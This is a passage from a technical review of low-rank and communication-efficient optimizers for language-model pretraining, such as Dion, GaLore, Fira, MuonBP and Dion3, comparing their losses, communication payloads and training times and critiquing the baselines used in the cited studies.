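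| The weakest kept directions are mostly noise | Orth-Dion at a fixed rank of 360 | Loss well below 3.303 |
| Some blocks need fewer directions than others | Fixed ranks per block, copied from the end of an adaptive run | Loss near 3.282 |
| Resizing the thin matrices brings in new directions | Random rank changes with the same average | Loss near 3.282 |

The first control would be easy to run, because the same researchers had already run the adaptive code in a separate timing test and overridden its decisions to keep the rank fixed. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the fixed-rank results, where more directions always helped, unless the benefit reverses somewhere between ranks 192 and 384. The step size is a less likely cause, since an orthogonalized update of rank 357 is only about 4% smaller than one of rank 384.

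Without these controls, the experiment shows that this implementation of Ada-Orth-Dion does better than fixed-rank Orth-Dion, but not that adapting the rank is the reason.

### Rank fraction and model size

A width of 768 is small, and the effect of a given rank fraction on loss may depend on model size. Ahn and colleagues trained Dion at a half, a quarter and a sixteenth of the model's width and compared it with Muon at three model sizes. In the smallest models, the three fractions gave visibly different losses. At 3 billion parameters, a half and a quarter roughly matched Muon, and a sixteenth came close. They conclude that reducing the rank fraction hurts larger models less.

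Low-rank Dion can match Muon and still need more steps than full-rank Dion. In the same paper, Dion at full rank needed fewer steps than Muon to reach a given loss at every model size, which the researchers attribute to more accurate orthogonalization. If Dion at half of full rank only equals Muon, then halving the rank has removed that advantage. Full-rank Dion would be a better baseline than Muon for measuring the effect of rank alone.

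A smaller fraction of a larger model's width can still be more directions in total. A sixteenth of the width is 48 directions in the smallest model (width 768) and 192 in the 3-billion-parameter model (width 3,072). The result is therefore consistent with a required rank that keeps growing, but more slowly than the width.

Larger models in these experiments also trained with larger batches, from 1.0 million to 8.4 million tokens. Larger batches reduce gradient noise, which could make the gradient more concentrated and so easier to compress, although a separate experiment on 120-million-parameter models suggests the opposite. The table gives the number of steps each optimizer needed to reach a loss of 3.4.

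| Tokens per batch | AdamW | Muon | Dion, full rank | Dion, a quarter of full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | 14,172 | 18,017 | 16,662 | 17,209 |
| 4.2 million | 2,248 | 1,318 | 1,062 | 1,631 |
| 16.8 million | 1,577 | 870 | 663 | 1,118 |

Cutting Dion's rank to a quarter added 3% to the number of steps with the smallest batch, and 54% and 69% with the two larger ones. This may be because a run with large batches has few steps, and a low-rank optimizer needs many steps to cover all the useful directions. So batch size alone probably doesn't explain why low rank worked so well for the 3-billion-parameter model. But the larger models trained for more steps, which gave error feedback more time to apply what it had stored.

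This experiment used the same learning rates for every batch size. That may be why Muon and Dion both did worse than AdamW at the smallest batch size, and it could also explain some of the growing disadvantage of low rank.

The rank fraction Dion needs to match AdamW also depends on the setting. In Ahn and colleagues' 120-million-parameter models, trained with 4 million tokens per batch, Dion matched AdamW at an eighth of full rank. In the 320-million-parameter comparison above, with half a million tokens per batch, it needed a quarter of full rank. AdamW benefits less from large batches than Muon or Dion does, so it was a weaker baseline with the larger batch.

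In a blog post, Ahn and colleagues extrapolate the trend to the size of Llama 3 405B, which is 135 times as large as any model they trained, and suggest that Dion would be "fully effective" there at fractions as low as 1/16 or 1/64. At a width of 16,384, those fractions are ranks of 1,024 and 256. Rank 256 is only a third higher than the rank of 192 that fell slightly short of Muon at 3 billion parameters. It would be enough only if the required rank hardly grows while the width increases more than fivefold, and results from three model sizes are not enough to support that.

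At very low rank fractions, Dion does worse than DeMo, an optimizer that compresses momentum with a discrete cosine transform. Ahn and colleagues therefore tried a two-stage version of Dion. The first stage sends 6 of 768 directions between data-parallel devices and stores the rest for later. The second adds what arrives to a shared momentum buffer and compresses that buffer to 192 directions for the weight update. In a 120-million-parameter model, this gave a lower loss than either DeMo or ordinary Dion with the same data-parallel traffic, though it roughly doubled the optimizer's memory and computation. The data devices send at each step can thus have a much lower rank than the update applied to the weights.

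### AdaRankGrad and low-rank Muon

AdaRankGrad, which keeps a chosen share of the gradient's energy, shows almost no loss compared with Adam in its own paper. Refael and colleagues trained LLaMA models on C4 and report these perplexities:

| | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank Adam | 34.06 | 25.08 | 18.80 | 15.56 |
| GaLore | 34.88 | 25.36 | 18.95 | 15.64 |
| AdaRankGrad | 34.24 | 25.22 | 18.91 | 14.71 |

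AdaRankGrad's loss is 0.005 to 0.006 higher than Adam's at the three smaller sizes, but 0.056 lower at 1 billion parameters. Its advantage over GaLore shrinks from 0.019 at 60 million parameters to 0.002 at 350 million, then rises to 0.061 at 1 billion. The paper's text describes models of up to 350 million parameters and gives settings for three models, but the table has four, so it is unclear how the largest was trained. Nothing in the method suggests that its effect would reverse at this size. A difference in settings from the older runs seems at least as likely to explain the reversal as the larger model size.

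The Adam and GaLore results at 1 billion parameters match those in Zhao and colleagues' GaLore paper, so they are evidently not from new runs. Reusing published baselines can preserve their faults. For example, the same table lists a perplexity of 142.53 for a 1-billion-parameter model with low-rank weights, which Zhao and colleagues had also reported, but Glentis and colleagues trained such a model to 18.22. They suspect that the older run started with one of its two thin matrices set to zero, which can make the gradients vanish.

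Refael and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 8-bit optimizers. AdaRankGrad was ahead of Adam after 5.2 billion tokens (17.86 against 18.09) and after 10.5 billion (15.27 against 15.47), but Adam was slightly ahead by 15.7 billion (14.83 against 14.87). The run ended at about 2 tokens per parameter, while the usual target for compute-efficient training is roughly 20. Because Adam overtook AdaRankGrad near the end of such a short run, the result is weak evidence about which method would do better in a run of normal length.

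He et al. report that low-rank Muon generally matched or improved on full-rank Muon in pretraining GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with clearer gains in the relatively larger ones. They attribute this partly to the low-rank version leaving out weak directions, which may consist mostly of noise. An adaptive version of low-rank Muon sets the working rank from the momentum's stable rank.

They illustrate the point with artificial matrices. A tenth of the singular values are 1, the rest are 0.0001, and every entry has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, such noise has singular values of up to about 0.03, so it hides the weak directions. The aim is to recover the orthogonalized version of the noise-free matrix. Leaving out the weak directions, as the low-rank method does, gives an error of about 95% of the target's size. Muon's full orthogonalization replaces them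 with random ones here, which raises the error to about 134%. The low-rank method is more accurate only because the example makes the weak directions unrecoverable. In Goyal and Ramkumar's threshold experiments, removing the weak directions from real momentum buffers made training worse.

### Stronger full-rank baselines

Glentis and colleagues tested whether low-rank methods match full-rank training. They trained LLaMA models on C4 and swept the learning rate for every method at 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. At 1 billion, they had enough compute to try only a few settings. Their stronger baseline is Stable-SPAM, a version of Adam that periodically sets the momentum to zero to erase the influence of batches with unusually large gradients. It also adjusts its limit on gradient size to the largest gradients seen so far.

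| | 60M | 130M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Adam | 30.05 | 23.13 | 18.76 | 16.52 |
| Stable-SPAM | 28.77 | 22.20 | 16.80 | 13.97 |
| GaLore | 34.58 | 25.31 | 19.37 | 15.57 |
| Fira | 30.34 | 22.96 | 16.82 | 15.10 |

Stable-SPAM has the lowest perplexity at every size. Fira nearly ties with it at 350 million parameters, which supports the view that low-rank optimizer state does less harm when the applied update still has high rank. GaLore remains well behind, though its loss gap to Stable-SPAM narrows from 0.184 at 60 million parameters to 0.108 at 1 billion, with rank set to a quarter of the width at both sizes. This fits the claim that low rank hurts larger models less, but the evidence is weak because there was no full sweep at 1 billion.

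That lack also affects the comparison with plain Adam. Adam's perplexity of 16.52 is worse than the 15.56 that Zhao and colleagues obtained with it at the same size and number of tokens. GaLore's apparent advantage over Adam at 1 billion parameters therefore probably comes from tuning. Fira's result may have been affected too. Training diverged at Fira's recommended learning rate, so Glentis and colleagues used a lower one and did not reproduce the published perplexity of 14.31.

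The benchmark isn't entirely fair to GaLore and Fira, which apparently did not get the two stabilizing techniques. Similar techniques helped the methods that factorize the weights. In a 1-billion-parameter model whose weight matrices are each the product of two thin ones, resetting the momentum and periodically rebalancing the two factors lowered the perplexity from 18.22 to 15.01. The same changes lowered the perplexity of SLTrain, which adds a sparse matrix to the low-rank one, from 15.40 to 14.37 and brought its loss within 0.028 of Stable-SPAM's. Stabilizing GaLore and Fira might have closed some of their gaps as well.

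In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison. They used the hyperparameters from the original papers and trained each method once at each model size. At 350 million parameters, full-rank training reached a perplexity of 19.43, GaLore 19.87 and Fira 17.40. Fira's loss was 0.110 lower than that of full-rank training. In Glentis and colleagues' runs, Fira's lead over plain Adam was almost the same, at 0.109, and replacing plain Adam with Stable-SPAM eliminated it.

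The table brings the main results together. Gaps are in loss, and a positive number means that the low-rank method did worse.

| Method | Study | Model size | Tokens | Gap to Adam or AdamW | Gap to a stronger full-rank baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dion, rank 384 | Nakamori and colleagues | 320M | 3.2B | −0.038 | +0.055 (Muon) |
| Orth-Dion, rank 384 | Nakamori and colleagues | 320M | 3.2B | −0.045 | +0.048 (Muon) |
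| Ada-Orth-Dion | Nakamori and colleagues | 320M | 3.2B | −0.066 | +0.027 (Muon) |
| Dion, half or a quarter of width | Ahn and colleagues | 3B | 63B | – | about 0 (Muon) |
| AdaRankGrad | Refael and colleagues | 350M | 6.4B | +0.006 | – |
| AdaRankGrad | Refael and colleagues | 1B | 13.1B | −0.056 | – |
| AdaRankGrad, 8-bit | Refael and colleagues | 7B | 15.7B | +0.003 | – |
| GaLore | Glentis and colleagues | 350M | 7.8B | +0.032 | +0.142 (Stable-SPAM) |
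| GaLore | Glentis and colleagues | 1B | 13.1B | −0.059 | +0.108 (Stable-SPAM) |
| Fira | Glentis and colleagues | 350M | 7.8B | −0.109 | +0.001 (Stable-SPAM) |
| Fira | Glentis and colleagues | 1B | 13.1B | −0.090 | +0.078 (Stable-SPAM) |

All the negative gaps are in the Adam column, and no low-rank method in the table clearly beats a stronger baseline. The token count for the 3-billion-parameter Dion model is uncertain because the paper's batch size and number of steps multiply to 252 billion rather than 63 billion.

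AdaRankGrad has no entry in the last column, but its 1-billion-parameter models and the benchmark's were trained on the same amount of C4. Its perplexity of 14.71 is lower than the benchmark's results for GaLore and Fira, and its loss is 0.052 higher than Stable-SPAM's. This comparison is approximate because the runs used different code.

### Measures other than perplexity

Two models with the same perplexity can differ in other ways. Shivagunde and colleagues compared full-rank training with five low-rank methods at 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. The methods were GaLore, Fira, SLTrain, ReLoRA and CoLA, which replaces each weight matrix with two thin ones separated by a nonlinear function. They tested the final models on 11 tasks without fine-tuning and took 16 other measurements of the weights, the activations and the loss around the final weights.

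The ranking by perplexity did not carry over to the tasks. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size, but CoLA led in several task categories at 130 and 350 million parameters. Chance may account for part of this. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, the 60-million-parameter models scored between 53% and 61%, with a standard error of about 5 points for each. BLiMP, a grammar test, has a standard error of only about 0.15 points. There, the order of the models follows their perplexity except for CoLA:

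| 60M model | Perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fira | 31.13 | 76.4% |
| CoLA | 33.47 | 73.4% |
| Full-rank | 34.12 | 74.8% |
| GaLore | 34.91 | 74.1% |
| SLTrain | 35.71 | 73.0% |
| ReLoRA | 42.76 | 70.1% |

Shivagunde and colleagues tested whether the other measurements add information beyond validation loss by using 90 checkpoints to predict the average task score. When they held out one model size at a time, predictions from validation loss alone had a correlation of 0.873 with the real scores. Adding eight of the other measurements raised the correlation to 0.913, while those eight alone gave only 0.498. The improvement may be somewhat exaggerated because they picked the eight for having a consistent relationship with task scores at all three sizes, so the held-out size had already influenced the choice. The 90 checkpoints also come from only 18 runs.

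Shivagunde and colleagues also tested whether different methods reach the same region of weight space. They averaged the weights of two models in varying proportions and found the highest loss between them. For every pair of methods, this peak was 2 to 8 above the average loss of the two models, and it grew during training. They conclude that each method reaches a distinct solution. But they had only one run per method, so they couldn't check whether two full-rank runs with different seeds would also have a high peak between them. Their results therefore don't show that low rank causes the peaks.

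Random changes to the weights generally raised the loss faster after full-rank training than after low-rank training, but changes along the weights' strongest singular direction raised it more slowly. Some researchers expect models in flatter regions, where the loss rises more slowly, to generalize better, but earlier studies cited in the paper found only a weak relationship between flatness and generalization.

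At 350 million parameters, the weight changes between successive checkpoints had nearly the same effective rank under GaLore and Fira as under full-rank training. Each GaLore update had a rank of at most 256, but four refreshes of its subspace are enough to cover all 1,024 dimensions. Despite the similar effective ranks, GaLore's perplexity was slightly worse than that of full-rank training, while Fira's was much better.

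The rank of the weights themselves predicted the loss even less well. Full-rank training had the highest value on every rank measure but not the lowest perplexity. ReLoRA's weights had a higher effective rank than those of CoLA and SLTrain, but its perplexity was 29.99, compared with 19.58 for CoLA and 20.64 for SLTrain. ReLoRA's activations were also closest on average to those of the full-rank model. These runs put ReLoRA at a disadvantage, because they left out the initial phase of full-rank training that the ReLoRA paper recommends.

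## How much communication and time a lower rank saves

At the ranks where Dion and its variants come closest to Muon's loss, they hardly reduce the data that devices send. Much lower ranks reduce it more, but training time falls by a smaller percentage and sometimes barely falls. Other methods cut the same traffic without thin factors, and some match Muon's loss.

### The break-even rank

Sending two thin factors, with (m + n)r numbers, takes less data than sending a full m × n matrix only if

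r < mn / (m + n).

The limit is half the width for a square matrix and 558 for a 768 × 2,048 matrix, which is 73% of the shorter side.

Each layer of the 320-million-parameter model that Nakamori and colleagues trained has four 768 × 768 attention matrices and three 768 × 2,048 feed-forward matrices. The table gives the size of the thin factors as a share of the full gradient, assuming every block has the same working rank.

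| Working rank | 768 × 768 | 768 × 2,048 | All attention and feed-forward matrices | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 25% | 17% | 20% | 69% |
| 192 | 50% | 34% | 40% | 76% |
| 357 | 93% | 64% | 74% | 90% |
| 384 | 100% | 69% | 79% | 92% |

Rank 384 is the break-even point for the attention matrices, so compressing them at that rank saves nothing. Ada-Orth-Dion's average rank of 357 saves only a little more. The last column includes the vocabulary matrices, which hold 61% of this model's parameters. Because the Dion variants leave these matrices uncompressed, even rank 96 would cut the total by less than a third, and at that rank Dion's loss was higher than AdamW's.

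In large models, vocabulary matrices add little to the payload, so its size depends mostly on the rank fraction. A sixteenth of full rank would shrink a square matrix to 12.5% of its size. A large saving therefore requires large models to train well at such low fractions, which nobody has shown beyond 3 billion parameters.

### What the optimizer exchanges under sharding

The percentages above apply to plain data parallelism. Ahn and colleagues also count the traffic for two kinds of sharding. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) splits the weights, gradients and optimizer state across devices, as the third stage of ZeRO does. Tensor parallelism gives each device a permanent slice of every matrix, and the device computes its part of every multiplication. The table applies their formulas to a square matrix of width n and gives the traffic as a share of the full matrix.

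| | AdamW | Muon | Dion, r = n/2 | Dion, r = n/4 | Dion, r = n/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallel, gradient averaging | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 13% |
| FSDP, extra traffic | 0 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Tensor parallel, extra traffic | 0 | 100% | 156% | 64% | 13% |

Under tensor parallelism, Dion has to orthogonalize a matrix spread over several devices. This adds 2.25r² to the payload and lowers the break-even rank to about 36% of the width.

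Nakamori and colleagues trained the 320-million-parameter model with FSDP across eight GPUs, with no replicas. The GPUs therefore exchanged full-size gradients in every run, and Dion sent more data than AdamW regardless of rank. A low rank could only reduce the extra traffic that orthogonalization adds.

Whether Dion sends less data than Muon depends on the Muon implementation. Ahn and colleagues assume an all-gather, which gives every device the whole matrix, so all devices repeat the same orthogonalization. The Muon code that Microsoft publishes alongside Dion uses an all-to-all exchange instead. Each device collects a different matrix, orthogonalizes it and returns the pieces to the devices they came from. With D devices and enough matrices to keep them all busy, each device sends about 2mn/D numbers per m × n matrix.

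When FSDP splits an m × n weight matrix along n, Dion's main exchange is an all-reduce of an m × r matrix, where r is the rank. In a standard all-reduce, each device sends about 2mr numbers because it passes on partial sums and then finished sums. By this estimate, Dion sends less than the all-to-all version of Muon only if r is below n/D, where D is the number of devices. On eight devices, the threshold is n/8, and at r = n/2 Dion would send four times as much as Muon.

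The optimizer's exchange is also a small part of the total communication. Under FSDP, each device typically fetches the weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then sends gradients, which comes to about 3mn numbers per matrix. Eliminating all of Muon's extra traffic would cut the total by a quarter if Muon uses an all-gather, and by about 8% if it uses an all-to-all exchange on eight devices.

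### Timing Dion and its variants

In the 320-million-parameter runs, Orth-Dion reached Dion's best loss in about 11% less time. It needed 12–13% fewer steps, so each step must have taken about 2% longer. The time saved came entirely from needing fewer steps, because Orth-Dion sends as much data as Dion at the same rank.

Nakamori and colleagues also timed a model with 17.1 billion parameters, under conditions that make communication unusually important. The model has only four layers, each 16,384 wide, and its largest feed-forward matrices are 16,384 × 43,776. They ran it with FSDP on eight Nvidia A40 GPUs, which have slower links than the GPUs normally used for pretraining. Each batch had 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens, 1/32 as many tokens per step as for the smaller model. The optimizer's work doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so it takes up a larger share of the step with this small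 batch than it would in a real run.

The researchers ran 50 steps and averaged the times of all but the first. With a rank fraction of 0.25, Orth-Dion was slightly slower than Dion because of its QR step. Ada-Orth-Dion was about as fast as Dion, but the researchers overrode its rank adaptation and held the rank fraction at 0.2325. They chose this value, 93% of Dion's, because the adaptive rank in the smaller model had averaged 93% of 384. The measured time includes estimating effective rank at each step, but not resizing the thin matrices.

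This test shows that a 7% lower rank can save enough time to offset the QR step, but it would take a full training run to find what rank the 17.1-billion-parameter model would settle at. Dion would presumably also run faster at the lower rank. The claim that Ada-Orth-Dion gives a lower loss at the same time per step combines a loss from one model with a step time from another.

Nakamori and colleagues say the Dion variants save time over Muon in this setting because their payload is smaller. Much of the saving may instead come from doing less arithmetic. By Ahn and colleagues' formulas, Muon needs about 280 trillion operations to orthogonalize one of the largest matrices, while Dion at a quarter of full rank needs about 28 trillion for its whole update. A test that measures only the total time per step can't separate the two effects.

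Ahn and colleagues' speed test used Dion at full rank, so it doesn't measure what a lower rank saves either. On 16 H100 GPUs, Dion trained a 3-billion-parameter model to a given loss two to three times as fast as AdamW, and faster than Muon. Part of the gain came from larger batches, which fit in memory because Dion's optimizer state is smaller. At full rank, sending thin factors instead of the gradient would double the data sent for a square matrix.

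*MuonBP* (Khaled, Ozkara and colleagues, 2025) independently timed Dion on a model with 160 million parameters. Training with Dion ran at 45.6 trillion operations per second on each GPU, compared with 50.9 trillion for Muon and 52.8 trillion for AdamW. Dion was slower here despite its lower operation count. It relies on QR and Cholesky decompositions, which GPUs run less efficiently than the plain matrix multiplications in Muon's Newton–Schulz step. The paper cautions that the comparison is small and that results could differ at a scale where Muon's orthogonalization takes longer.

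### EDGC in full training runs

The most direct evidence of time saved over long runs comes from EDGC, which adjusts PowerSGD's rank based on the entropy of the gradient's entries. Yi and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models for 230,000 iterations each. The 2.5-billion-parameter model ran on 32 V100 GPUs with 32-gigabit links between machines, and the 12.1-billion-parameter model ran on 64 H100s with 400-gigabit links. They compared EDGC with uncompressed training, PowerSGD at a fixed rank, and Optimus-CC, which applies fixed low-rank compression with error feedback to selected parts of the traffic.

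| | Uncompressed | PowerSGD | Optimus-CC | EDGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5B, days | 18.44 | 18.14 | 18.01 | 15.74 |
| 2.5B, perplexity | 17.95 | 22.37 | 17.97 | 17.95 |
| 12.1B, days | 6.88 | – | 6.42 | 5.77 |
| 12.1B, perplexity | 8.73 | – | 8.84 | 8.87 |

Compared with no compression, EDGC cut communication time by 45.8% in the smaller model and 46.45% in the larger one. Total training time fell by 14.6% and 16.1%.

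The smaller model lost almost no quality. In the larger model, the loss rose by 0.016, and accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points on all six tasks that Yi and colleagues tested. They call the results comparable and point out that the model had not fully converged. The consistent drop still deserves attention, though there was apparently only one run per method. EDGC needed 2.1% more iterations to match the perplexity of training without compression, which reduces the time saved in the larger model to 14.4%.

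EDGC trained the smaller model 13% faster than PowerSGD, at a much lower perplexity. But PowerSGD's results are hard to reconcile. Its loss was 0.22 above that of uncompressed training, which suggests a low rank, but a low rank should have saved more than 1.6% of the training time. In a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, a fixed rank of 64 also saved almost no time but preserved the perplexity. PowerSGD may have been badly configured in the larger test, for example without an uncompressed period at the start.

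The 345-million-parameter model gives a better picture of what a fixed rank can do. The table shows communication time over 30,000 steps.

| | No compression | Rank 64 | Rank 32 | Rank 16 | EDGC's rank rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.04 | 3.02 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 1.88 |

EDGC's perplexity was close to rank 64's, while rank 16's was substantially worse. In this range the time is nearly proportional to the rank, so a fixed rank of about 40 would have taken as long as EDGC. Yi and colleagues did not test that rank, and they credit part of EDGC's result to its uncompressed start. A run that started uncompressed and then used a fixed rank would show whether adapting the rank helps.

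### Why time falls less than data

The possible saving depends on how long the devices wait for each other:

share of training time saved = share of time spent waiting × reduction in waiting.

For the 12.1-billion-parameter model, a 46.45% reduction in communication saved 16.13% of total training time, which implies that communication took up about 35% of that time. Yi and colleagues report 34% on the 400-gigabit network. They say the share would rise to 87% on a 32-gigabit network, where the same reduction would save about 40% of the training time. The 87% looks like a calculation, since making communication 12.5 times slower and leaving everything else unchanged gives the same share. For Llama-34B, over the first 10,000 iterations on a fast network, EDGC cut communication by 33% and training time by only 6%.

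Compression takes time. In the 345-million-parameter model, rank-64 factors contain 12.5% as many numbers as a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and 8% as many as a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix. Yet communication time fell by less than 1%, because Yi and colleagues count compressing and decompressing as part of it. If sending a tenth of the data takes about a tenth of the time, then roughly 90% of the three hours went into compressing and decompressing. Faster GPUs would shorten that work, but they would usually come with faster links, which reduce the benefit of sending less data.

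Compression can also make devices wait for communication that would otherwise overlap with computation. In ordinary data-parallel training, devices can average the gradients of later layers while still computing those of earlier ones. Dion exchanges its thin matrices in two rounds during the optimizer step, after the backward pass. The second round can't start until the devices have averaged and orthogonalized the result of the first. Software can overlap the rounds of different blocks, but these small exchanges may still cause more waiting than a larger exchange that overlaps with the backward pass.

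Ahn and colleagues tried applying the compressed gradients one step late in their two-stage version of Dion, so that devices could send them during the next forward and backward pass instead of pausing to exchange them. The delay slowed learning, but the loss stayed below that of ordinary Dion with the same amount of communication.

Every exchange also takes some startup time, regardless of its size. Amsel and colleagues sped up Muon by combining all matrices of the same shape into one exchange, without reducing the amount of data. For a 1-billion-parameter model in eight shards, this cut the optimizer step from 80.7 to 52.1 milliseconds. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it saved only 2–6%, because orthogonalization took up most of the step.

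### Orthogonalizing the full matrix less often

MuonBP keeps Muon's full-rank updates but assembles and orthogonalizes the full momentum matrix only on every fifth step. On the other four, each device orthogonalizes the piece it already holds, which requires no extra communication. This cuts the optimizer's extra traffic by 80%. Khaled and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 A100 GPUs and compared MuonBP with BlockMuon, which never assembles the full matrix.

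| 8B model | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 117.3 | 14.47 |
| Muon | 105.1 | 12.90 |
| MuonBP | 113.4 | 12.77 |
| BlockMuon | 114.8 | 13.68 |

MuonBP took about 7% less time per step than Muon, and its loss was 0.010 lower. BlockMuon saved little more time than MuonBP and did clearly worse. At twice the learning rate, BlockMuon's perplexity rose to 24.68, compared with 12.97 for MuonBP and 13.40 for Muon. Occasional full orthogonalization is evidently enough to keep training stable, at least in this setup.

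These timings also limit how much time reducing Muon's overhead could save here. Adam needs no orthogonalization and no extra communication, and its steps took only about 10% less time than Muon's. A low-rank optimizer could save more time than that only by also compressing the gradients that data-parallel devices average, which MuonBP leaves at full size.

### Selecting rows or columns

*Dion2* (Ahn, Amsel and Langford, 2025) replaces Dion's thin factors with a selection of rows or columns. At each step, the optimizer picks the rows of the momentum buffer with the largest sums of absolute values. It orthogonalizes only those rows, updates the matching rows of the weight matrix, and then shrinks only the selected rows of the buffer. The other rows keep accumulating gradients, which serves as error feedback.

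An update with r selected rows has rank at most r, like Dion's, but takes less data to send. The r rows of an m × n matrix hold rn numbers, compared with (m + n)r for two thin factors. For a square matrix, that is half of Dion's payload at the same rank, and it is less than the full matrix whenever fewer than all m rows are selected.

With a quarter of the directions per step, Dion2 reached a loss of 2.635 in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 2.623 for Muon. In a 304-million-parameter model, choosing a quarter of the rows at random worked almost as well as choosing the largest rows, with a loss of 2.930 compared with 2.926. Dion2 also finished with a lower loss than Dion in the smaller model. If random rows do this well, finding the strongest singular directions can't be essential, provided that the optimizer keeps what it leaves out of each update.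 The loss rose considerably in an ablation that shrank the whole buffer at every step.

The timing test for Dion2 measured only computation, in a four-layer model on four devices where it had no communication advantage over Muon.

### What Dion3 changed

Dion3 keeps Dion2's selection and adds the normalization from NorMuon, a variant of Muon that gives each row its own step size. It also groups exchanges by matrix shape and uses a form of Newton–Schulz that takes less compute because it operates mostly on a small square matrix. Amsel and colleagues found and fixed a rounding problem in the weight update that had made their first implementation perform worse than Muon and NorMuon.

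They also swept the learning rate for each selected fraction f and found that the best rate is proportional to 1/√f, so it should double when only a quarter of the rows are selected. Selecting fewer rows makes the update smaller, and the higher rate restores its size. The Dion2 experiments used the same rate for every fraction, so some of the 0.012 gap to Muon may have come from a poorly tuned learning rate.

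With these changes, selecting rows no longer raised the loss. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Dion3 reached its lowest loss when it selected an eighth of the rows, about 0.01 below the loss of a tuned NorMuon. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, selecting a quarter of the rows gave losses 0.011 to 0.027 lower than NorMuon's. Those larger models trained on only 10 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter for the largest, so the 1-billion-parameter result is better evidence about a run of normal length.

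For a 7-billion-parameter model on four GH200 GPUs, Muon's optimizer step took 26 times as long as AdamW's, while Dion3's took 4 times as long. Dion3 was faster than Muon because it did less arithmetic, since communication was not limiting the speed. Amsel and colleagues estimate that the optimizer step takes 1% to 17% of training time in models trained with Muon. Making that step six times as fast would save about 1% to 14% of training time.

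Dion3 sends only the selected rows when assembling sharded matrices. Compressing the gradient averaging between full copies of a model is harder, because the devices must agree on the rows before they have combined their buffers. They would agree if they chose rows at random with a shared seed. Amsel and colleagues describe such compression as a possibility for large clusters, and Microsoft documents it only for the original Dion.

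### Smaller payloads and rarer exchanges

The payload of two thin factors grows in proportion to the rank r, while TSR-Adam, another low-rank optimizer, sends an r × r matrix, whose size grows with r². For a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix at rank 1,024, the r × r matrix holds 0.4% as many numbers as the full gradient, and the two thin factors hold 12.5%. TSR-Adam's advantage shrinks as the rank rises, and at rank 8,192, half the matrix's width, the shares are 25% and 100%.

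LoRDO combines low rank with infrequent synchronization. The two reductions multiply, so sending half the data once every ten steps leaves 5% of the traffic. Synchronizing less often also avoids most of the time spent starting exchanges, which a lower rank cannot reduce. But the devices' weights drift apart between exchanges, whereas Dion makes the same update on every device at every step.

### Use in large models

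Of these optimizers, Muon has the clearest record in large production models. Microsoft's documentation cites Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 as evidence that orthogonalized updates work at scale, but it cites no comparable model trained with Dion, Dion2 or Dion3. It calls Dion a legacy optimizer, although Dion is the only optimizer it covers that supports tensor parallelism.

According to Amsel and colleagues, Moonshot AI kept Muon's overhead manageable when training Kimi K2 mainly through the model's architecture and how it split the work across devices. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, so most of its matrices are small even though the model has a trillion parameters. Moonshot also placed different layers and experts on different devices, which spread out the orthogonalization with little extra communication and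 without limiting the rank of the updates.
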